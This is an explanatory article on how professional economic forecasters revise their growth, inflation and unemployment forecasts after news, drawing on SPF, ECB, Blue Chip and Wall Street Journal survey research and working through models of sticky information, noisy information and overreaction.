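Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, first put euro-area growth in 2023 at 0.5%. The forecast error was +0.4 points, less than a quarter of the error for the United States. The economy nearly stagnated, as the panel had expected, but the initial downturn was much smaller than predicted. In June 2023 Eurostat reported that GDP had fallen by 0.1% in both the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, which met the two-quarter definition of a recession. Even on those figures the total fall was only about 0.2%, and in July Eurostat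 revised the first-quarter figure to zero.

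## How does news change a growth forecast?

Between August and November 2022, the SPF panel cut its growth forecast for the second quarter of 2023 from 1.5% to 0.2%. Between the two survey deadlines, panelists saw three employment reports, two updated estimates of GDP growth for the second quarter of 2022, and the first estimate for the third quarter. The Fed also raised its target range by a total of 1.5 percentage points. The GDP reports were fairly good, so other news, or the panelists' reading of it, must have outweighed them.

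### Models and judgement

SPF panelists use both formal models and subjective judgement, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts*. More detail is available for Europe, because the ECB asks its own panel every five years how its members forecast. The ECB's *Forecast processes and methodologies* (2024) summarises the answers 41 institutions gave in late 2023.

Most of the forecasters (83%) used several models, mainly because some models do better for particular variables or horizons. The most common type was a single equation that relates growth or inflation to a few other variables without a full theory of the economy. Forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Even for short-term inflation, where models played the largest role, only 24% relied almost entirely on them. The share relying mainly on judgement rose from about 30% for forecasts up to a year ahead to 60%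 for forecasts four to five years ahead.

News also changes growth forecasts through the assumptions forecasters put into their models. For example, 56% of respondents based their oil price assumptions on the prices of futures, contracts that fix a price for later delivery. A jump in futures prices can therefore lower a growth forecast before any damage appears in GDP data.

Forecasters rely on judgement much more for probabilities than for point forecasts, which are single numbers such as 2.1%. Judgement was the main basis for over 75% of the probability distributions, compared with about 40% of the point forecasts. More than 60% of respondents linked their point forecasts for growth and unemployment, but only 40% linked the probabilities. If American forecasters work in a similar way, a shock can change their probabilities a lot and their growth forecasts only a little. That may partly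 explain why the November 2022 SPF panel combined a growth forecast of 2.1% for late 2023 with a 43.5% risk of a fall.

### Which releases matter most

Jacobs (2026) finds in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, published by the Cleveland Fed, that the most important news for short-term forecasts is about the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, a form of government debt. Unemployment news matters most for forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment. News about the Treasury bill rate tends to be more informative about revisions to inflation and interest-rate forecasts.

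Unemployment matters so much for a GDP forecast because the unemployment rate comes out every month, and the latest figure is usually more recent than any GDP estimate when panelists finish their answers. This relationship holds only on average, and other news can outweigh it. In August 2022, for example, the panel raised its estimate of job growth in the same round that it cut its 2023 growth forecast by a full percentage point.

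Forecasters also have to choose what to study. *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) uses more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters to measure how they divide their attention between the Fed and the economy. When the Fed communicates more, forecasters pay more attention to the Fed and to the topics it emphasises. Their forecasts of near-term policy improve, but those of the economy and Treasury yields get worse. Their views of the economy also move closer to the Fed's. If many panelists follow the Fed in this way, they are likely to share its mistakes, and averaging their forecasts won't remove those mistakes.

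### Why revisions fade with the horizon

A bad quarter usually has less effect on the growth forecast for a quarter a year away than on the forecast for the next one. Suppose growth tends to return to a trend rate $\mu$, and a shock keeps a share $\rho$ of its effect from one quarter to the next. If $g_t$ is growth in the current quarter, the forecast for $h$ quarters later is

$$E_t[g_{t+h}] = \mu + \rho^h (g_t - \mu).$$

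If news changes the estimate of current growth by $s$ points, the forecaster should revise the later quarter by

$$R_h = \rho^h s.$$

For example, a forecaster might expect growth of 2%, the trend rate, in every quarter. Weak data then suggest that GDP is shrinking at an annual rate of 2% in the current quarter, so $s = -4$. If half of the effect disappears each quarter, the forecasts for the current and the next four quarters become −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75%.

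Growth returns to trend in this example, but GDP never returns to the path the forecaster first expected. The revisions add up to −7.75 points at annual rates, which leaves GDP about 1.9% below that path after five quarters. If the shock hits in the first quarter of a year, the forecast of annual-average growth falls by about 1.5 points for that year and 0.4 points for the next. Most of the second cut reflects the low level of GDP at the start of the second year, since growth during that year is almost back to normal.

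The next table compares this example with three rounds of the SPF. The figures are changes in the median growth forecast since the previous round, in percentage points at annual rates.

| Round | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example ($s=-4$, $\rho=0.5$) | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| February 2009 | −4.1 | −2.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
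| November 2022 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| August 2026 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The February 2009 survey, taken during the financial crisis, fits the model best. According to the Philadelphia Fed, the panel cut its growth forecast for the current quarter from −1.1% to −5.2% and for the next quarter from 0.8% to −1.8%, but hardly changed its forecast for the third quarter. This may be partly because many panelists expected help from the government, since the survey included special questions about a new fiscal stimulus package.

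The November 2022 revisions don't fit the model of a single fading shock. The panel barely changed its forecast for the current quarter and made its largest cut to the forecast for two quarters later. News about something that takes time to affect spending can produce this pattern, and higher interest rates are the obvious candidate. In August 2026 the largest revision was also not for the current quarter, although the changes were small. The model describes reasonably well what happens after a sudden fall in output, but it leaves out shocks that build up slowly. It also leaves out rebounds, such as when factories reopen after a strike.

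European forecasters also expect the effect of higher oil prices to fade. Respondents to the ECB survey said that a permanent 10% rise in the oil price would significantly lower their growth forecasts for two years and that the effect would generally fade after three. Only 20 of them answered the question for GDP, and they said the size of the effect depended on whether strong demand or disrupted supply had raised the price.

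Recent news should matter little at the longest horizons. Close to 60% of the European respondents said their five-year growth forecast could be read as potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain. About 40% said this was only sometimes true, because some shocks could last five years. The SPF panel's annual forecasts of August 2026 show little sign of a lasting shock. The panel expected growth of 2.1 to 2.4% in each year from 2026 to 2029, according to the Philadelphia Fed.

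### Revisions without a change of mind

A revision to past GDP data can change an annual growth forecast even when the forecaster has learned nothing about the future. The November 2026 SPF was already public by 17 November, when Chinn discussed it. On 25 November, the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth by 0.9 points, which makes the level of GDP about 0.2% higher. A panelist who keeps every later quarterly growth rate unchanged must still raise annual-average growth by about 0.1 points for 2026 and another 0.1 for 2027. The SPF can't show this change until its next round, in February 2027.

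The passing of time has a similar effect. In each new round, someone who forecasts average inflation for a year can replace an expected monthly figure with the published one. This changes the annual forecast even if their view of the remaining months stays the same. Researchers therefore prefer forecasts of a value on a single date when they want to count real changes of mind.

### How often forecasters change their numbers

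Mitchell and Pearce (2015), in *Direct Evidence on Sticky Information from the Revision Behavior of Professional Forecasters*, used forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal* survey, which was then monthly. Their data run from March 2003 to December 2013, with an average of about 54 economists per round. The newspaper prints each economist's name next to the forecast, so Mitchell and Pearce could follow individuals and count how many left their forecast for a given date unchanged from one month to the next.

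| Forecast | Share leaving it unchanged in an average month |
|---|---|
| Ten-year government bond rate | About one third |
| Unemployment rate | 30 to 45% |
| Federal funds rate | 55 to 65% |

The typical economist changed an unemployment forecast about twice every three months. Economists were more likely to revise after larger changes in the variable they were forecasting, and they were more sensitive to new information after the 2008 financial crisis. A panel of forecasters may therefore respond much faster to a shock than its revisions in quiet months suggest. There was only weak evidence that economists who revised more often were more accurate.

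Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) counted revisions in the ECB SPF and, according to Mitchell and Pearce, found that panelists updated their inflation forecasts about every four months on average. Because the survey is quarterly, this means that about three quarters of the panel revised in a typical round.

Forecasters often make large changes when they revise. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, studied about 100 forecasters a year in a Bloomberg survey of US inflation from 2010 to 2019. Each month about 43% of them changed their forecast of inflation for the year, and the average change was 0.25 percentage points. Rounding to one decimal place can't explain changes that large, though it could hide very small changes of view. Forecasters also revised less often as the end of the year approached, even though they learned more about the final result from each month's inflation figure.

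Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which forecasters dislike three things: being wrong, being far from the consensus and changing their published number. In each month a forecaster's loss is

$$(f-\pi)^2 + r(f-F)^2 + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{forecast changed}\},$$

where $f$ is the forecast, $\pi$ is actual inflation and $F$ is the average forecast. The number $r$ measures how much the forecaster cares about the consensus, and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost of any revision. One reason for such a cost might be that clients lose confidence in a forecaster who keeps changing course.

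A simplified case shows why the forecast jumps. If $r=0$ and we consider one month at a time, the forecaster revises only when the squared gap between belief and published forecast is greater than $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the forecaster tolerates a gap of up to about 0.22 points. Suppose the forecaster's expectation and published forecast both start at 2.5%, and bad news lowers the expectation by 0.1 points in each of three months. The gap is 0.1 after the first month and 0.2 after the second, so the published forecast stays at 2.5%. In the third month the gap reaches 0.3 and the published forecast drops to 2.2%. Someone reading only the published numbers would think that all the news had arrived in that month.

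In the Bloomberg data, forecasters were more likely to revise when they were far from the consensus, and their new forecasts were usually closer to it. Copying is one explanation, since users of Bloomberg's terminals can see the consensus and everyone's latest forecasts in real time. But forecasters who read the same data would also move closer together without copying anyone. In the ECB's survey, 80% of respondents said that higher uncertainty had not made them pay more attention to their peers, although they may already have been paying attention.

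The fixed cost of revising a forecast may differ between inflation and growth. For either variable, though, an unchanged forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster ignored the news. Testing whether unchanged forecasts make the average forecast move too slowly requires comparing revisions with later forecast errors.

### Disagreement after a shock

Forecasters who agreed before a shock and saw the same data can still disagree afterward because they interpret the news differently. In the fading-shock model, suppose two forecasters expect 2% growth in every quarter, then learn that growth in the current quarter is 4 points weaker than they expected. The first thinks that 30% of a shock survives each quarter, and the second thinks that 70% does. For the next quarter, the first now expects growth of 0.8% and the second expects −0.8%.

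The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* calls the panel's wide range of views a little surprising, because good statistical methods are well known and forecasters mostly have the same data. But judgement leaves plenty of room for differences. In November 2022, for example, the panel was split over the risk of a fall in GDP.

Forecasters normally disagree less as the date they are forecasting gets closer. In the *Wall Street Journal* data, the highest and lowest unemployment forecasts were 1.5 to 2 points apart ten months ahead, 1 to 1.5 points apart four months ahead, and still about a point apart two months ahead. Baley and Turén found that inflation forecasters revised more often during the turbulent years of 2008–09 and 2020–21, and that their revisions varied more and their errors rose sharply.

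A panel that disagrees widely can still produce a decent consensus. Weitz (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, compared GDP forecasts from the SPF with those of company finance chiefs. The finance chiefs disagreed three times as much as the professionals, but their consensus matched the professionals' because individual errors cancelled out. Errors cancel only when they differ from person to person, so a larger panel doesn't help if a shock misleads nearly everyone in the same direction.

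### The uncertainty each forecaster states

Disagreement is how far apart forecasters' predictions are, while uncertainty is the range of outcomes each forecaster considers possible. Either can change without the other. For example, ten forecasters who all predict 2% growth don't disagree, even if each thinks growth could be anywhere from −3% to 7%.

Averaging everyone's probability distributions mixes the two together. With $N$ forecasters, whose distributions have means $m_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the combined distribution is

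$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2.$$

Suppose two forecasters each give a growth forecast with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both forecasts have a mean of 2%, the combined standard deviation is also 1 point. If one has a mean of 1% and the other 3%, the combined standard deviation rises to about 1.4 points, although neither forecaster has become less certain.

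The ECB reports that the standard deviation of its panel's combined probability distributions has been higher since 2020 for most variables and horizons. Most respondents said the world had become more uncertain, and about 10% said they had also become better at assessing uncertainty. The combined figure alone doesn't separate individual uncertainty from disagreement among respondents. Three quarters of respondents said their accuracy had worsened notably since 2020, which gave them reason to be less confident. Del Negro (2024) also notes that professional forecasters' errors for growth and inflation rose dramatically after the pandemic began. Yet only two respondents to the ECB's survey routinely checked whether their probability distributions were accurate.

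*An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) found strong evidence that forecasters also become more certain about a fixed event as it approaches, as a standard model of learning predicts. The best way to see whether a shock has raised their stated uncertainty is therefore to compare forecasts with the same horizon, such as those made in two successive Novembers for the following year.

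In the simplest version of that learning model, even terrible news makes a forecaster more certain, because any extra information narrows the range of outcomes. Uncertainty rises only if the forecaster concludes that the economy has become more volatile. Baley and Turén simulated such an increase in volatility, first with forecasters who knew about it and then with forecasters who didn't. The second simulation better matched the large forecast errors of the turbulent years, which suggests that forecasters were slow to realise how volatile inflation had become.

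### Business sentiment and recession probabilities

The Fed publishes the Beige Book, a written summary of what businesses and community leaders in its twelve districts report about the economy, eight times a year. A Cleveland Fed study, *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025), used a statistical model to turn these reports into recession probabilities. These probabilities are separate from those in the SPF, but they show how pessimistic reports can raise the estimated risk of a recession while output is still growing.

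The researchers used a language model to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. With $P$ positive and $N$ negative sentences, sentiment is

$$S = \frac{P-N}{P+N},$$

which runs from −1 to +1. They averaged this over the twelve districts and estimated how it had related to NBER recessions since 1970. Starting in January 1985, they produced a probability for each Beige Book using only the reports available by then.

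The method worked very well for more than 30 years. For identifying whether the economy was in recession in a given month, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 separates recessions from expansions perfectly. The best threshold for declaring a recession was a probability of 26%. After 2021 the probabilities became erratic. They exceeded 50% in November 2022, in October and November 2023, and in April 2025, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Model Based on Beige Book Text Predicts a 24% Chance of Recession* (2025), but no recession followed.

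New tariffs explain the drop in sentiment in April 2025, but the two earlier episodes have no such specific cause. Before 2021, sentiment was better when GDP growth was stronger and worse when inflation was higher. Afterwards, neither growth nor inflation had a statistically significant effect, while the estimated effect of the federal funds rate became five times as large. Sentiment was also strongly negatively correlated with a newspaper-based index of uncertainty about economic policy, which had been unusually high and volatile since 2021.

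Uncertainty may therefore have made businesses gloomy without making them cut back enough to cause a recession. The evidence for this is limited, because the later period covers less than four years and the regression has five explanatory variables. The same public worries could also drive both the uncertainty index and the Beige Book, because each draws on what people were saying about the economy.

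The SPF panel's risk estimates rose at similar times. The anxious index was close to one half in November 2022, and it rose again a year later despite a very strong GDP report. Panelists may have responded to the same mood as the business contacts, or they may have read the Beige Book, but two episodes are too few to tell.

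## Do forecasters revise too little or too much?

A panel's average growth forecast moves too little when news arrives. Individual panel members often revise too much, although the evidence for GDP is weak. Both findings can be right, because averaging the forecasts cancels some individual errors and leaves others.

### Revisions should be unpredictable

A forecast that uses all available information changes only in response to news, and nobody can know in advance whether news will be good or bad, so one revision should not help predict the next. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test using successive forecasts of the same quarter or year. Forecasters underreacted if more cuts usually follow a cut, because they could have made the whole cut at once, and overreacted if increases usually follow it.

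Let $F_t$ be the forecast of a value $x$ at time $t$, and let $R_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$ be the revision. If $F_t$ is the best possible forecast, the best guess of the next forecast is $F_t$ itself, so

$$E_t[R_{t+1}] = E_t[F_{t+1}] - F_t = 0.$$

The same reasoning applies to forecast errors. If the statistical agency publishes $x$ at time $T$, then $F_T = x$ and the error is the sum of all the revisions still to come:

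$$x - F_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T.$$

A revision should therefore predict neither later revisions nor the final error.

The SPF panel's forecasts of 2023 growth show signs of both underreaction and overreaction. The panel cut its forecast in three successive surveys in 2022 and never lowered it again, which looks like underreaction. But growth came in well above the reduced forecasts of August and November, which looks like overreaction. Bad news can also arrive several times in a row by chance, so it takes decades of forecasts to tell whether forecasters consistently revise too little or too much.

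### Late updating and the average forecast

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared a panel's average forecast errors with its average revisions. For a value $h$ quarters ahead, they estimated

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = c + \beta\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $F_t$ now stands for the average forecast. If $\beta$ is positive, growth usually turns out even lower than forecast after a cut and even higher after an increase, which means that the panel underreacts. A negative $\beta$ means that it overreacts.

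The size of $\beta$ has a direct interpretation in the sticky-information model, which Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002. Each quarter, a forecaster updates with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of information rigidity. Forecasters who update learn all available information, and the rest keep their old forecasts.

A share $1-\lambda$ of the panel has updated this quarter, a share $(1-\lambda)\lambda$ last did so one quarter ago, and so on. The average forecast is therefore a mixture of new and old information:

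$$F_t x_{t+h} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j E_{t-j}x_{t+h}.$$

All the terms after the first add up to $\lambda$ times last quarter's average forecast, so

$$F_t x_{t+h} = (1-\lambda)E_t x_{t+h} + \lambda F_{t-1}x_{t+h}.$$

Solving for the fully informed forecast $E_t x_{t+h}$ and subtracting the average forecast from both sides gives

$$E_t x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}).$$

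The actual value differs from the fully informed forecast only by later news, $v_{t+h,t}$, which nobody could have known at the time. Adding that news to both sides gives the regression:

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + v_{t+h,t}.$$

The slope is thus $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. The average time between updates is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or $1+\beta$ quarters. A slope of 1.2 implies that $\lambda = 1.2/2.2 \approx 0.55$ and that forecasters update every 2.2 quarters on average, or about every six to seven months.

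Suppose bad news lowers the fully informed growth forecast for some future quarter from 2% to −2%. With $\lambda = 0.55$, the panel's average falls to 0.2% in the first survey after the news, −0.8% in the second and −1.3% in the third. The first cut is 1.8 points and leaves the average 2.2 points too high, about 1.2 times the cut. The average fails Nordhaus's test because each cut predicts another, even though every forecaster who updates adopts the fully informed forecast.

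### Noisy information

Taken literally, sticky information describes professional forecasters poorly. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that in an average quarter only 2% of SPF panelists left their GDP growth forecast unchanged, and 18% left their unemployment forecast unchanged. Some of the GDP revisions may only reflect new data for past quarters, but a typical panelist clearly doesn't ignore the economy for half a year. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest a looser reading, in which $\lambda$ measures how slowly forecasters change their interpretation of the data.

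Their other explanation is that everyone updates every quarter but sees the economy imperfectly. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of this quarter's value carries over to the next, and that forecaster $i$ observes a noisy signal, $s_{i,t} = x_t + \omega_{i,t}$. The forecaster can't tell how much of a surprising signal is noise, so the best response is to move only part of the way towards it:

$$F_{i,t}x_t = G s_{i,t} + (1-G)F_{i,t-1}x_t.$$

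The weight $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when signals are noisier. If the noise differs from person to person and averages out to zero, the panel's average forecast is $G x_t + (1-G)F_{t-1}x_t$. The panel has then moved by $G(x_t - F_{t-1}x_t)$ and still has $(1-G)(x_t - F_{t-1}x_t)$ to go. Looking $h$ quarters ahead multiplies both quantities by $\rho^h$, so their ratio stays the same:

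$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = \frac{1-G}{G}\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \varepsilon_{t+h,t}.$$

This is the sticky-information equation with $1-G$ in place of $\lambda$. A slope of 1.2 now means that forecasters put 45% of the weight on new information and 55% on their old forecast.

The two models can be tested against each other by comparing rigidity across variables. A forecaster with sticky information updates everything at once, so $\lambda$ should be the same for GDP, inflation and interest rates. With noisy information, rigidity can vary because some variables are harder to observe than others. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found clear differences among 13 SPF variables, which favours noisy information. In a panel covering twelve countries, persistence and noise explained about 20 to 30% of the differences in rigidity between variables and countries, which supports the model but leaves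 most of the variation unexplained.

### Estimates for inflation, GDP and unemployment

The well-known figure of six to seven months between updates is for inflation forecasts. Unemployment forecasts are somewhat less sluggish, according to both Bordalo and colleagues and *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020). GDP forecasts are less sluggish still. The table converts each estimated slope into $\lambda$ and an average time between updates.

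| Variable | Estimate from | Survey and years | Slope | Implied $\lambda$ | Months between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Coibion and Gorodnichenko | SPF, 1969–2010 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 6.7 |
| Unemployment | Bordalo and colleagues | SPF, 1968–2016 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| Unemployment | Angeletos and colleagues | SPF, 1968–2017 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| GDP growth | Bordalo and colleagues | Blue Chip, 1999–2016 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 4.7 |
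| GDP growth | Bordalo and colleagues | SPF, 1968–2016 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 4.3 |

The Blue Chip data come from *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, a sister publication of the *Economic Indicators* newsletter. The GDP slopes are for growth over four quarters.

These estimates are all imprecise. The inflation slope has a standard error of 0.50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 2.2, which corresponds to a range of just under four months to almost ten. The SPF slope for GDP has a standard error of 0.23 and is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

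Even if the GDP slope is right, using it would improve forecasts only a little. A slope of 0.44 means that after the panel cuts its growth forecast by one point, growth comes in 0.44 points below the new forecast on average. Applying this rule to the November 2022 forecast of 2023 growth, after a cut of 0.6 points, would have lowered it from 0.7% to about 0.4%, further from the actual 2.5%. Three months later, the same rule would have raised the forecast from 1.3% to about 1.6%, closer to the actual figure. These examples are rough because the forecasts were for annual-average growth.

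When Coibion and Gorodnichenko combined five SPF variables, including GDP and unemployment, revisions explained only about 2% of the variation in forecast errors. Most errors come from events after the survey. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also cite Christopher Crowe's calculation that using revisions to correct consensus forecasts would have lowered their mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

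### How individuals can overreact while the average underreacts

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on each forecaster's own revisions and errors. If forecasters make the best use of what they know, the slope should be zero even when their information is noisy, because their own revisions shouldn't predict their errors.

| Variable | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individual forecasters |
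|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, SPF | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| GDP growth, Blue Chip | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Unemployment, SPF | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Inflation (GDP deflator), SPF | 1.41 | 0.18 |

The individual slope was negative, indicating overreaction, in 14 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in eight. For GDP, individual overreaction appears only in the SPF, where the estimate has a p-value of 0.09, and the Blue Chip estimate is indistinguishable from zero. For unemployment, individual forecasters clearly underreact.

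An example with two forecasters shows how the SPF's GDP result can arise. Forecasters A and B both start with a growth forecast of 2%, and each then sees a different report on the economy. Growth is 0% in a bad quarter and 4% in a good one. In either case, one report is two points too high and the other is two points too low. Because the reports' errors are as large as growth's swings around 2%, the right response is to move halfway from the old forecast to the report. A and B overreact by moving 60% of the way.

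| Quarter | Forecaster | Report (%) | New forecast (%) | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (growth 0%) | A | −2 | −0.4 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Bad (growth 0%) | B | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Bad (growth 0%) | Average | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Good (growth 4%) | A | 6 | 4.4 | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| Good (growth 4%) | B | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Good (growth 4%) | Average | 4 | 3.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

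A's errors have the opposite sign to A's revisions, and B never revises. A regression of errors on revisions across the four individual forecasts gives a slope of −0.17, which indicates overreaction. The average forecast moves by only 1.2 points when growth changes by 2, so its slope is +0.67, which indicates underreaction.

The reason is that A and B can't see each other's reports. Someone who had both would average them, cancel the noise and forecast growth exactly. The average of the two reports should therefore get far more weight than either report alone, but A and B in effect give it only 60%. If both had moved halfway, the individual slope would have been zero and the slope for the average 1.

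Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with a theory they call diagnostic expectations. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people overestimate the probability of outcomes that seem typical of what they have just seen. Suppose a weak employment report raises the true probability of a recession from 10% to 20%. The report brings recessions to mind, so a forecaster might put the probability at 30%.

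In their model, forecasters give news $1+\theta$ times the correct weight. In the two-person panel, $\theta$ is 0.2, and the average forecast would underreact at any value below 1. They estimate $\theta$ at about 0.5 across all the series, but their formula for the individual slope implies only about 0.18 for the SPF's GDP forecasts. The model can't explain individual underreaction, including the unemployment result.

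It predicts that the average forecast adjusts faster when forecasters have more information in common, because each forecaster then misses less of what the others know. This fits the evidence that average forecasts adjusted faster in recessions and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Random mistakes could also make individuals appear to overreact. If a forecaster accidentally enters too high a number, the result is an upward revision followed by a negative error. Angeletos and colleagues found 57 extreme values among 7,438 inflation forecast errors and thought many were typos, such as an extra digit. Bordalo and colleagues still found overreaction after removing outliers and comparing errors for one quarter with revisions for a different quarter, so that a single typo couldn't affect both. That comparison doesn't rule out a passing mood that shifts a forecaster's predictions for every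 quarter at once.

### Too little at first, too much later

A single slope averages over everything that happens after a shock, so it can hide a change from underreaction to overreaction. Angeletos and colleagues looked for this change by following forecasts quarter by quarter. They used two shocks from an earlier study by Angeletos, Collard and Dellas, one that accounts for most of the business-cycle movement in unemployment and one that accounts for most of it in inflation. Using US data for 1968 to 2017, they compared the path of each variable after its shock with the SPF's median forecasts made three quarters earlier.

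After a bad shock, unemployment peaked in about the third quarter and was back to normal by about the twelfth. Unemployment forecasts were too low at first and later too high, because forecasters still expected weakness after unemployment had begun to recover. The errors changed sign after about four quarters for unemployment and six for inflation. Angeletos and colleagues found the same pattern with Blue Chip forecasts and in data from 1984 onwards. The timing is uncertain, since another method gave sign changes at about five and eight quarters, and the published error bands are only 68% confidence intervals.

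They explain the pattern by assuming that forecasters receive noisy information and believe shocks last longer than they do. Suppose a shock raises unemployment by one percentage point, and 80% of the effect remains from one quarter to the next. Forecasters notice half of the effect at once, and in each later quarter they notice half of what they had missed. They expect the part they have noticed to last indefinitely.

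| Quarters after the shock | Actual effect on unemployment (points) | Forecast one quarter earlier (points) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.07 |

At first, forecasters underestimate a shock's effect because they have noticed only part of it. By the third quarter they have noticed nearly all of it, and their main mistake is expecting it to last.

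This may explain why different tests have produced opposite results. The largest revisions come soon after a shock, so tests that compare forecast errors with revisions mostly detect the early underreaction. Alexandre Kohlhas and Ansgar Walther instead compared errors with the latest value of the variable, which gives more weight to later quarters. They found that GDP growth forecasts tended to be too high when current growth was high and too low when it was low.

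Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, found the same sequence in forecasts of output. He studied unexpected news about oil supply that immediately raised the real price of oil by 10%. The Blue Chip consensus forecast for the level of output a year ahead fell by 0.1% straight away, but output a year later was down by 0.3%. Output kept falling relative to its earlier path for almost twelve quarters. After that, forecasters were too pessimistic.

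Cai offers a simpler explanation than noisy information. Forecasters seem to expect that output a year from now will be as far below normal as it is today. Their forecasts are therefore too optimistic while the damage is growing and too pessimistic once output starts to recover. Consumer prices jumped most at the start and then eased, so the same habit should make forecasters overreact from the beginning, and Cai found that they did.

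The SPF panel's forecasts for 2023 resemble the late stage of this pattern. Panelists had seen GDP fall for two quarters in early 2022, and their current-quarter forecasts were still too low in every quarter of 2023. But they also expected higher interest rates to do further damage, so extrapolation from past weakness can't be the only reason their forecasts were too low.

### Clients, crowds and contests

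Forecasters may also have reasons to publish something other than their best guess. Someone who worries about looking inconsistent might choose the forecast $F_t$ that minimises

$$E_t(x-F_t)^2 + \alpha(F_t-F_{t-1})^2,$$

where $\alpha$ measures the dislike of changing course. The best choice satisfies

$$E_t x - F_t = \alpha(F_t - F_{t-1}),$$

which has the same form as the equations for sticky and noisy information. A slope of 0.44 could therefore mean that forecasters know all the news but hold back part of their revision, as forecasters in 63 countries may have done before recessions.

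Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that forecasters underreact mainly to protect their reputations. They argue that academics have the most reason to protect theirs, because they forecast only for an outside audience. Yet academics were the least sluggish group in the Livingston Survey, with a slope for inflation of 0.45, compared with 0.62 for economists at non-financial companies and 0.82 for those at commercial banks. It is debatable whether academics have the most reason, since bank economists may have clients who dislike sudden changes. Consumers are better evidence, because nobody tracks an individual household's forecasts. They also underreacted when forecasting inflation, with a slope of 0.74.

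The slope for the whole Livingston panel was 1.02, higher than for any of the three groups. Noisy information could explain this too, because averaging across more forecasters cancels more of the individual noise that lowers the slope.

Some forecasters may prefer to stay close to the consensus. This would make them underreact to their own information, so it can't explain the SPF's negative slope for GDP. When Bordalo and colleagues controlled for how far each forecaster had been from the previous consensus, individuals still overreacted, often more strongly than without the control.

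Other forecasters may want to stand out. If only the most accurate forecaster wins attention, they have a reason to put too much weight on information their rivals lack, because being right along with everyone else wins them none. That would look like overreaction. It should be strongest where readers can see who made each forecast, but for GDP the anonymous SPF has the negative slope, while Blue Chip, which prints names, doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because the Blue Chip data start only in 1999, and because many SPF panelists also publish forecasts under their own names and may submit the same numbers to the SPF.

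Forecasters may also try to keep their annual growth forecast steady, which means offsetting good news about one quarter with a lower forecast for another. That can look like overreaction in the quarterly forecasts even if the forecaster has judged the year as a whole correctly. This may have happened in May 2023, when the SPF panel kept its growth forecast for the year unchanged but moved the weak quarter from the third to the fourth. The published medians don't show whether any panelist was offsetting one quarter against another.

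### Shared errors and changing relationships

Errors that forecasters share, for example because they all relied on the same misleading GDP estimate, remain in the average forecast. This shared noise makes a panel look less sluggish than it is. In the two-person example, suppose both reports also contain a common error of one point, equally likely to be up or down. If A and B still move 60% of the way, the slope for the average forecast falls from 0.67 to 0.33. With a larger common error, the slope would turn negative and the panel would seem to overreact. Coibion and Gorodnichenko repeated their analysis with a method that allows for shared noise and got nearly identical results, so shared noise probably doesn't distort their estimates much.

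A more basic objection is that forecasters may have no stable tendency to underreact or overreact. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon question whether overreaction is a regularity. If the economy changes in ways that nobody can foresee, a slope estimated over fifty years may combine periods of underreaction and overreaction without accurately describing any of them.

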